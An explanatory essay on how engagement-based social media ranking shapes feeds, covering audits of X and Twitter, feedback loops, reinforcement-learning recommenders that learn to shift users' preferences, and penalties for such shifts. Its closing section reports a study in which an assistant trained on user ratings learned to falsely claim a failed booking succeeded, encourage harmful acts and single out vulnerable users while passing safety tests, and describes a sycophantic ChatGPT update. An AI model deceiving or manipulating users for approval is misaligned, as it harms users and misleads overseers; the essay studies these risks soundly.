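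Participants then arranged an ideal news feed for an invented person. They rated these feeds as more satisfying than a reference feed built to maximise engagement, and the feeds also drew on more reliable sources. In choosing items, participants weighed accuracy and diversity against what the person would find entertaining or relevant, and considered the person's social circumstances.

The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24, half of them women. Kim and colleagues excluded anyone whose stated and revealed preferences matched, because they wanted to study how people understand the gap between the two, not whether it exists. This ruled out only four people, and 34 others passed the screening, but such a small group of paid volunteers cannot show how common the gap is among young adults. A reliability rating applies to a whole news outlet, so a sound article from a poorly rated outlet would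 count as low quality. And since participants built the feed for somebody else, the study cannot show whether they would have kept using it themselves when tired.

### The case for engagement data

Behavioural data still have advantages that no survey can match, most obviously quantity. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their responses to more than half a million videos. To get that person's opinion on even one in a hundred of those videos, a company would have to ask three or four questions a day.

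Good intentions are also hard to fake in behaviour. A person can tell a researcher that they want more investigative journalism because it sounds respectable, but they would have to keep opening the articles for their engagement data to show the same preference. Kim and colleagues had participants curate for an invented person partly to reduce such flattering answers. Some behaviour is also fairly reflective. Someone who taps "not interested" or mutes an account has stopped scrolling to say what they do not want, and X gives these actions large weights.

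The data are less well protected against people who write posts to provoke a response. Mick reports that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, the ranking no longer counts predicted replies to a post with that label, but Mick could not confirm that X had switched this on.

Engagement data are morally appealing because they keep the designer's taste out of the feed. An editor who finds sailing dull may never print anything about it, but a model trained on behaviour will show sailing content to people who watch it, even if nobody at the company likes sailing. Facebook moved in this direction when it replaced EdgeRank with machine learning. Engineers no longer had to guess whether people preferred photos to text, and the answer could differ from one user to the next.

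This defence works better for the predictions than for the weights. A model can estimate from behaviour that post B has a 0.03 chance of a comment, but nobody can work out from that behaviour whether a comment should count for two likes or fifteen. A company could test several sets of weights and keep whichever brought the most people back the following month. Its staff would no longer be choosing the weights by taste, but they would still have chosen return visits as the goal.

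## Which values an engagement ranking promotes

A ranking can fill a feed with angry or amusing posts even when its goal, such as return visits, and its weights on replies and likes contain nothing about anger, pleasure or politics. This happens because the ranking promotes anything that tends to accompany the actions it rewards.

### How a score favours something it leaves out

Suppose 1,300 posts compete for the 35 places in a feed, and the software ranks them only by the predicted chance of a reply. 130 of the posts are angry. The chance of a reply averages 12% for angry posts and 10% for the others. Within each group, the chances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

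To reach the top 35, a post needs about an 18% chance of drawing a reply. About 9 angry posts and 26 others meet that threshold. Angry posts are a tenth of the candidates but a quarter of the feed, even though they draw only modestly more replies, because the feed takes only the highest-ranked posts, where a small difference in averages matters most. This can happen without anyone at the company having thought about anger, and the ranking would favor jokes in the same way if they drew more replies.

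Real posts show correlations of this kind. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. X's formula has no term for party either, yet Nature Asia (2026) reports that in 2023 its algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets.

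Saying that a feed "has values" may mean that its posts express them, that its design serves them, or that its designers hold them. These values can differ. A post about a beach holiday expresses pleasure. The design that put it at the top may serve advertising, which brings in the vast majority of platforms' revenue according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). The engineer who set the weights may care about neither. Facebook's 2018 formula, for instance, favored divisive posts, though its staff did not intend this.

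### Nineteen values in a feed

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) measured the values that posts on X express. They used a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. Caring, for example, lies opposite achievement. The list also includes tradition, humility, hedonism (pleasure) and stimulation (excitement and novelty).

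A language model, GPT-4o, read each post with its images and links and rated how strongly it expressed each value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The researchers checked the model on about 4,500 posts that at least four people had also rated. Its ratings differed from the human average by 0.95 points, while a single person's differed from the other people's average by 1.07. The model did slightly worse than a person on stimulation, where the differences were 1.05 and 0.93 points. *Whose Values?* (2025) found from 32,370 judgements by 1,079 people that people often disagree about which values a post expresses, so the ratings are closer to an average opinion than to a fact about the post.

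To get a value's strength in a whole feed, the researchers added up its labels over the top 20 posts and gave less weight to posts further down:

strength = sum over posts of (label ÷ log₂(position + 1))

The first post counts in full, the third for half and the fifteenth for a quarter. A value's strength would be about 42 if all 20 posts expressed it as strongly as possible. The table shows the averages for X's own "For You" ranking.

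| Value | Average strength | Spread (±) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 8.86 | 4.31 | 21% |
| Stimulation | 7.13 | 3.08 | 17% |
| Values with a personal focus | 4.14 | 3.70 | 10% |
| Values with a social focus | 1.55 | 1.97 | 4% |

Hedonism and stimulation were the strongest of the 19 values, and personal values were well over twice as strong as social ones. But even hedonism's figure corresponds to an average label of only about 1.3 out of 6. The scores also vary widely. For social values, the spread is larger than the average, so many scores must have been close to zero and a few much higher.

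Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say these figures support the view that engagement ranking favours individualistic values. The figures fit that view but can't establish it, because the study used only posts from the For You feed, with no chronological feed for comparison. If people on X mostly post jokes and gossip, almost any ordering of posts would score high on hedonism.

A high score for a value such as caring is not necessarily good for the reader either. The researchers gave the model two example posts, and one of them, about a child killed while carrying a white flag, they had labelled 6 for caring. A feed full of such posts would score very high on caring but might leave its readers in despair.

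### Feeds ranked by the values people chose

In the same study, 47 participants could set a slider for each of the 19 values, from −1 for less to 1 for more. The software scored each post by a weighted sum, using the sliders as weights and value labels instead of predicted actions. If someone set caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, a post with labels of 4 for caring and 2 for achievement would score 4 − 1 = 3. The software sorted about 210 posts from each participant's For You feed by score and displayed the top 20.

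Posts that expressed no value fell in the ranking, so every group of values became stronger. The strength of self-transcendence, Schwartz's group for the welfare of other people and nature, rose by 4.47. Openness to change, which includes independence and stimulation, rose by 3.83. Conservation (security, tradition and the like) rose by only 1.31, and self-enhancement (wealth, power and achievement) by only 1.27. Participants wanted more concern for others, but they did not reject the lively content X already showed them.

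The researchers compared the new order with X's using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 (about 22% agreement) to 0.67 (about 84%).

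Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. A tau near zero supports a weaker claim, that X's order carried little information about those values. If X had ranked posts against those values, tau would have been clearly negative. The new score also ignored engagement except to break ties, and all the posts had already passed X's filter. Among professional basketball players, height may be a poor predictor of who scores most, though it helped nearly all of them become professionals. Similarly, X's ranking could have been related to these values across everything posted that day but not within the 210 posts that passed the filter.

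The reordering was also less obvious to participants than the tau suggests. When they saw their own feed beside X's without labels, people with access to all 19 sliders picked the right one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an earlier experiment that ranked feeds by a single value, 141 people were right 76% of the time. Some of the difficulty may come from what people use the sliders for. One volunteer who talked through his choices raised achievement because he wanted posts about AI. Each participant used the system for only one session, so nobody knows whether they would have stayed with the feeds they designed.

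### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which the value-labelling study did not do. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users, some of whom took part up to four times. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked Twitter feed, and the researchers fetched the first ten from the person's chronological feed at the same moment. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

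The table gives the main averages. The last column shows the difference divided by the standard deviation across users' chronological feeds. The rows for posts about politics alone use the standard deviation for all posts.

| What participants reported | Chronological | Engagement | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Reader's own anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
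| Posts hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wants posts like this (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants political posts like this (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The difference in authors' anger was larger among political posts, at 0.75 standard deviations. Posts from the engagement feed also left readers with a worse opinion of the other political side and a slightly better one of their own. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranking would make readers happier and less angry, since companies test whether people come back to their feeds. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

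Users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more overall, but they liked its political choices somewhat less. Even the political posts averaged 0.47 on a scale where 0 means indifference, so most people were content to see them.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so posts. They gave a post 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness. But nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, and the feed had fewer posts from the other side.

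When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, they greatly reduced it and avoided the extra tilt towards the reader's own side. That second version relies on the researchers' judgement as well as the users'. Both versions were exploratory and chose from a very small pool of posts, half of which the engagement ranking had already picked.

### What an audit can and can't show

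Each participant supplied both feeds at the same moment, so differences between people cannot explain the result. Auditors often express the difference between two feeds as an amplification ratio. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses a version in which 0% means that a kind of content is equally common in both feeds. By that measure, Twitter's software amplified hostility to the other side by about 36%.

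The ratio reflects everything the software did, including its search for posts by accounts the person did not follow, so it does not show whether the weight on replies, the search or some later adjustment was responsible. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) similarly criticizes the wider literature for measuring what X's feed shows without examining the algorithm's components.

Researchers can get round this by building the ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to different feeds around the 2024 US election. Before the election, moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one, and afterwards they were nearly 80% more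 common. This suggests that Milli and colleagues' findings were not specific to Twitter's code in the month they studied, though their participants and Bluesky's users both lean left.

All these figures concern the values that posts express. Twitter's internal A/B tests are better evidence of what purpose the design served. Milli and colleagues cite them as showing that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform than the chronological feed did. Neither the figures nor the tests show what Twitter's engineers themselves valued.

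### What creators learn to post

People who post want readers and notice what gets them, but an audit leaves out this response because it takes the supply of posts as given. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that, through this response, ranking acts as a selection environment: it rewards some messages, people learn what spreads, and the posts available to everyone gradually change.

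There is good evidence that creators try to adapt to ranking algorithms. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research on creators who think algorithms favour provocative content and adjust their work accordingly. In interviews for *The Pin of Shame* (2025), creators described pinning an offensive comment to the top of the replies to shame its author, partly because they hoped the argument would bring their post more viewers. Creators may be wrong about the algorithm, but their beliefs about it still affect what they post.

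Adaptation can also weaken the signal that the ranking relies on. *CHASE* (2026) simulated this with three language models. One ranked documents, another rewrote them over 20 rounds to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. The ranking model stayed the same, but the features it rewarded became a poorer guide to quality. The simulation concerned AI search rather than social feeds, and its rewriting model may adapt faster than people do.

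Ordinary users may learn from the feed too. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people in a simulated network. Engagement ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's side. Participants came to overestimate how normal such posts were, and this overestimate was linked to a stronger intention to write them. But intentions are easier to change than habits, and in the Bluesky experiment the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared over eight weeks.

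If creators adapt to the ranking over several years, the Twitter audit understates the ranking's effect. Chronological feeds draw on the same posts, so they would have become angrier too, and the difference between the two feeds would not include that increase.

### Whether the feed mirrors its users

A defender of engagement ranking can accept all these figures and still argue that the feed only reflects what its users respond to, so if people answer angry posts more than calm ones, the users are at fault. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter's ranking made visible, calls this a common criticism of audits that use automated accounts, since the ranking software learned from real users.

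The reply is weak if it means that the engagement-ranked feed mirrors whom people chose to follow. The chronological feed already reflects those choices, and its posts were less angry. Milli and colleagues add that the ranking influences whom people follow, so even the chronological feed doesn't reflect users' choices alone.

In the example of 1,300 posts, the ranking exaggerates differences in what people do instead of mirroring them. Angry posts would get about 12% of the replies if people saw every post, but they fill a quarter of the feed. A defender could fairly answer that readers want the best 35 posts, not a representative sample, just as someone who slightly prefers curry to pasta may order curry every time. But that answer assumes that a reply is a sign of a good post.

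Engagement ranking also relies on the assumption that behaviour comes from the reader alone. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders in a simulated Reddit feed. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, though participants rarely gave rank as a reason for their choices.

To tell mirroring from amplification, researchers would need posts that no algorithm had filtered. They would show each person a random sample in random order, record what she did with each post and ask separately whether she wanted more like it. They could compare the mix in her actual feed with the mix she engaged with and the mix she asked for. If the feed contained much more anger than either, the ranking would be amplifying it. If the feed matched her behaviour but not her answers, the ranking would be mirroring her revealed preferences and missing her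 stated ones. The Twitter audit comes closest to this test, and its results for political posts suggest the second possibility.

More recent work on X had similar results. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the For You and chronological feeds of 715 US users, asked them about their values, and found that the algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with those values. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that the researchers suggest people were replying to posts they disliked, and a model that predicts replies would treat an argument as a success.

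Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company had since adjusted the algorithm and cut such "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). If he is right, the earlier amount of ragebait depended on X's settings as well as its users' tastes, because X could cut it sharply without first changing those tastes.

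## How the loop narrows data and can learn to change users

An audit compares two feeds at one moment, so it misses the effects of repeatedly retraining a recommender system on behaviour that its own feed produced. Over many rounds of retraining, the system's estimate of a person's tastes can narrow even if the tastes stay the same. The tastes may also change, and some kinds of recommender can learn to change them because this brings more clicks. Most studies that trace these effects step by step are simulations, in which the researchers program the users' behaviour as well as the recommender.

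### How the data narrow

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) give a small example in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*. One person likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the software first recommends dramas to both. They rate the dramas highly, so it recommends more, which they also rate highly. The two now appear to have the same taste, because the software has no record of how they would respond to anything else. This happens without either person changing or receiving a bad recommendation. Random recommendations would soon have revealed the difference, but they would have included many films that neither person wanted to see.

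*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) measured this kind of narrowing by simulating communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. In every round, ten new items appeared and each user picked one, guided by how much they expected to enjoy it and by its place in the list. Users picked the tenth item over the first only if they expected to enjoy it more than six times as much. The study compared six ways of ordering the list, including a random order and an ideal one based on the users' true enjoyment, which no real company can observe.

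The researchers trained some recommenders once, on 50 rounds of behaviour from before any personal recommendations. They retrained others after every round, on data that included users' responses to those recommenders' own recommendations. To measure overlap, they paired each user with the one the software treated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had picked by the number at least one of them had picked. If two people had each picked 50 items and shared 10 of them, the overlap would be 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%.

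Some overlap is good, since two people who love westerns should watch many of the same films, so the benchmark was the overlap under the ideal recommender. When recommenders were trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the benchmark and then fell back. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one pushed overlap above the benchmark, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. The users who enjoyed their items least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

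In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) studied popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to show popular items often and ignore most of the rest. They started with about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, produced a list for every user and added picks from the list to the user's records as if the user had watched and rated them. With all three recommenders they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round.

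The growth follows from simple arithmetic. If the picks are on average *θ* more popular than the films already in the data, adding *K* picks to *D* ratings raises the average popularity of the data by *Kθ* ÷ (*D* + *K*). With one pick per user, the first round would raise it by only 0.6% of *θ*. But after 20 rounds, the picks would make up nearly 11% of the data, and each round's recommendations would start from a higher average than the last. The formula assumes that recommended films are more popular to begin with, so it doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

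The mix of genres in users' records also moved further from its starting point every round. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's representation of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. Their simulated users had no tastes that could change, because they picked films purely by position in the list. A real viewer who hates superhero films would skip them even at the top, so the simulation probably exaggerates the drift. The drift was larger for women, whose records moved towards the mix of the whole population. Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, so that mix mostly reflected men's ratings.

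Engineers can slow the narrowing through exploration, which means showing some items they have little data on. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) cites a theoretical study by Google DeepMind in which random exploration of a large pool of items slowed the process. X's practice of lifting one little-seen post to around fifteenth place is exploration on a small scale. Krauth and colleagues instead propose a statistical correction that reweights users' responses according to how likely the software was to recommend each item, and it improved predictions in their simulations.

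### Ten rounds of calm and outrage

Now suppose the user's tastes can change. A feed shows her one item, either calm or outrage, in each of ten rounds. She clicks on a calm item with probability 0.5, however many she has seen. She clicks on the first outrage item with probability 0.4, and each outrage item she sees raises that probability by 0.1, up to 0.8.

| Round | Chance of a click on outrage | Expected clicks so far, always outrage | Expected clicks so far, always calm |
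|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

A short-sighted system maximizes only the next expected click. It compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows a calm item. The comparison is the same in the next round, so it shows calm items for all ten rounds and collects 5.0 expected clicks. A system that plans ahead shows outrage instead, which loses 0.1 expected clicks in the first round but collects 7.0 in total. Outrage is already ahead after four rounds, so the system does not have to plan very far. Even if the system values later clicks less than earlier ones, outrage is still the better choice as long as a click in the next round is worth more than about 0.52 of a click now.

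The planning system can learn to increase a user's appetite for outrage just from records in which people who had seen more outrage clicked on it more, without any concept of anger or persuasion. The calculation would be the same if the items were arias and the user was slowly learning to love opera, so it can't be used to determine whether the change is good for her.

A short-sighted system can reach the same result by accident. If exploration happens to put two outrage items in the feed, the chance of a click on the next one rises to 0.6. Outrage is then the better choice even for the next click alone, so the system will keep showing it once its estimates reflect the change. Exploration helps correct narrow data, but here it triggers a preference shift that the short-sighted system would otherwise have avoided.

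### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems that plan ahead using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. They call it user tampering when a recommender learns to change a person's opinions or preferences because the change will bring more engagement later.

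They describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for decisions made in sequence. At each step the software has a state, usually a record of recent recommendations and clicks. Its action is to recommend something. This leads to a new state with some probability, and the software receives a reward, such as 1 for a click. A discount factor sets the weight given to later rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans set it at 0.999 in their simulation, far above the 0.52 at which outrage starts to bring more total reward in the ten-round example.

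The state leaves out the person's actual opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob's friends appear in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add opinions to their causal diagram, a drawing in which arrows show what affects what. It then contains two routes from a recommendation to a reward:

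recommendation → clicks → reward

recommendation → opinions → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the software to use the first route. The second exists whenever recommendations affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. If changing someone's opinions can raise the total reward, the software can learn to do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between being able to tamper with users and actually doing so. A recommender exploits user tampering only if it would have learned to recommend something different, in at least one situation, in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

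To see whether this would happen, they simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, called "strong left", began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. When the recommender showed a left-wing user a right-wing article, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles rose, up to 0.75. Right-wing users shown left-wing articles likewise became more likely to click on right-wing ones. This behaviour was based on field research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

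Suppose each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user multiplies her chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 1.1. Showing her 30 left-wing articles would produce 12 expected clicks. Showing her seven right-wing articles first would produce only 0.7 expected clicks, but it would raise her chance of clicking on each of the 23 left-wing articles that follow to 0.75, for a total of about 18.

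The recommender used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total reward that will follow from each action in each state. It learned to tamper with users' preferences. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not tamper with the centrist, whose preferences nothing in the simulation could shift.

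Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation. Their result therefore shows that a standard method will find and use such an effect with no prior information about it, but not that real users can be polarised this way. They also tried a simple rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then kept to whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards, so a company would have lost little by avoiding the tampering, but repeated training still produced the tampering strategy.

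One possible remedy is to reward the software according to a model of what the user liked at the start, so that changing her tastes earns no extra reward. But people also change for their own reasons. If the woman with the sailing videos took up gardening, a recommender tied to her old tastes would keep showing her sailing videos.

### Why short-sighted software may not be enough

Another remedy is to train the software to maximise only the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show how this can fail in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions, by making its users easier to predict, or by driving away the unpredictable ones. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to change or drive away users hidden if the software behaves as though the incentive were absent, and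 warn that a change in the training method can lead the software to act on it.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A program trained only on the current reward should defect, and those trained by basic methods nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each was still learning only from its current reward. Copies that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their earlier cooperation when they were compared with the others, so they survived.

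A short-sighted form of Q-learning sometimes failed too, even without a population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, its records made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increased interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further and the audience shift faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. These extra changes appeared only among recommenders whose predictions were right more than 60% of the time. Moving the programs between separate copies of their environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, worked in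 the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

Ordinary A/B testing could have the same effect as population-based training. Suppose a company tests two short-sighted feeds on users like the one in the ten-round example, and one feed has a bug that makes it favour outrage. After two rounds, the calm feed has 1.0 expected clicks and the outrage feed has 0.9, so a company that ends the test then fixes the bug. After ten rounds, the totals are 5.0 and 7.0, so a company that ends the test then keeps the bug. Longer tests are usually better because they measure more than a momentary reaction, but they also count the clicks a feed gained by changing its users.

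### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

A company could measure how much a recommender changes users' preferences and penalize that change, instead of trying to hide the incentive to cause it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this before a new recommender goes live.

The researchers start from logs of what users saw and what they chose. They train a model to infer each user's current preferences from this history, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, and check it by how well it predicts the next choice. They can then use the model to simulate how users would respond to a different recommender. They draw a list of items from that recommender, have the model predict the user's choice and resulting preferences, add that step to the history, and repeat.

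Carroll and colleagues then judge the predicted changes against two sets of preferences that they somewhat trust, without trying to define a bad change: the preferences a user started with and those she would have developed if she had received random recommendations. For each set, they ask how much she would have valued the items she chose if she had held those preferences. They train the penalised recommender to do well by both measures as well as by her preferences at the time.

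They tested the method on simulated users whose choices became more predictable, and so more profitable, when their preferences fell within certain parts of the possible range. The table gives average scores for the items users chose.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time (engagement) | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
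| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead produced the most engagement and the largest preference shifts. Judged by users' original preferences, what they now chose had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead stayed close to both reference points.

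Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of almost 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would accept voluntarily. Compared with the unpenalised short-sighted recommender, the loss is about 8%. The method also worked in a more realistic test, where they trained the recommender on the model's estimates of users and then scored it on the simulated users themselves. Judged by users' starting preferences, it scored 5.61, against −1.24 without the penalty.

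The reference points are open to dispute. Using people's starting preferences as the baseline penalises a new love of opera as well as a new addiction to outrage, and Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that keeps preferences static. Random recommendations also influence people, because they reflect whatever the catalogue contains. If creators have learned to post angry videos, the supposedly natural changes in preferences include the effects of watching those videos.

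### Boredom and fixed tastes

All these results depend on how tastes respond to exposure. If the user's tastes in the ten-round example were fixed, outrage would bring 4.0 clicks and calm 5.0, so planning ahead would not make outrage the better choice. If she got bored and each showing lowered her chance of clicking by 0.1, ten outrage items would bring 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0 clicks. Boredom can push a recommender towards variety, because the item it has just shown becomes less attractive.

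Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse the opposite case, in which people move towards what they already like and away from what they dislike. A user's liking for an item runs from −1 to 1. In one version of the model, where each showing has less effect than the one before, nine sailing videos move someone who starts at 0.1 for sailing to 0.71, and someone who starts at −0.1 to −0.71. The software can therefore get high ratings by picking anything a user likes slightly and repeating it until she loves it, without finding out what she liked best.

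Dean and Morgenstern also show how to avoid this. If the catalogue is varied enough, a recommender can choose a mix of items whose effects roughly cancel out, leaving the user's preferences almost unchanged. To do so, it has to learn those preferences, and every item it shows for that purpose shifts them slightly.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies software that treats tastes as fixed when they drift towards whatever it recommends. The software can still learn a population's preferences under some conditions. If it relies too heavily on its current best guess, it can polarise its users, and more exploration makes this less likely. In the ten-round example, where only one kind of item was habit-forming, exploration instead set off the change. In this model, people are drawn towards everything they see, so varied recommendations pull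 them in several directions.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. A filter bubble is a limited selection of items, and an echo chamber is a change in the user's interest caused by repeated exposure. Interest can fall as well as rise, so boredom counts as an echo chamber too. A user whose tastes stay fixed can be in a filter bubble without being in an echo chamber.

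### What is known of deployed recommenders

Large companies use recommenders that plan ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook has begun building reinforcement learning into its systems, and Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that significantly improved performance. X's published formula is closer to the short-sighted system because it adds up predicted reactions to a single post. Staff could still choose its weights through long tests, though.

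None of these simulations establishes that a deployed recommender has learned to change its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". An outsider would struggle to prove that a recommender had learned this, even with full access to the code. Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering as a case where the software would have learned something different if recommendations had no effect on people, and a programmer can remove that effect only in a simulation. Field experiments can show whether a feed changes people, which is a separate question from whether the software learned to do it.

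The evidence on narrowing is somewhat better. Lankireddy and colleagues cite a study of a real film service whose users received a narrower set of recommendations over time. Those who followed the recommendations had a positive experience, so narrowing does not always feel like a loss.

### Assistants trained on users' approval

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT can form an influence loop too. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company trains the model on those ratings, and users then rate the new model's answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and rated the answers, except in one setting, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings.

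In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users told the assistant that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The assistant learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

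Most of this differs from user tampering because the model earns approval from people as they are, without needing to change what they want. The closest case to tampering was a third setting, where users were undecided about doing something, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

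They then made most users harder to exploit. In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and the model received some background on each user. It learned to give harmful encouragement to those 2% and appropriate advice to everyone else. The background descriptions initially hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the result held without the hint.

The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying but steered more users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed nothing unusual, and when 2% of users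 were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they picked situations where they expected trouble. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of people reward bad answers, which seems plausible. The harm did not depend on long-term planning. Most conversations had one or two turns, and when the researchers used conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

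About five months later, a similar problem appeared in a product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April made it noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

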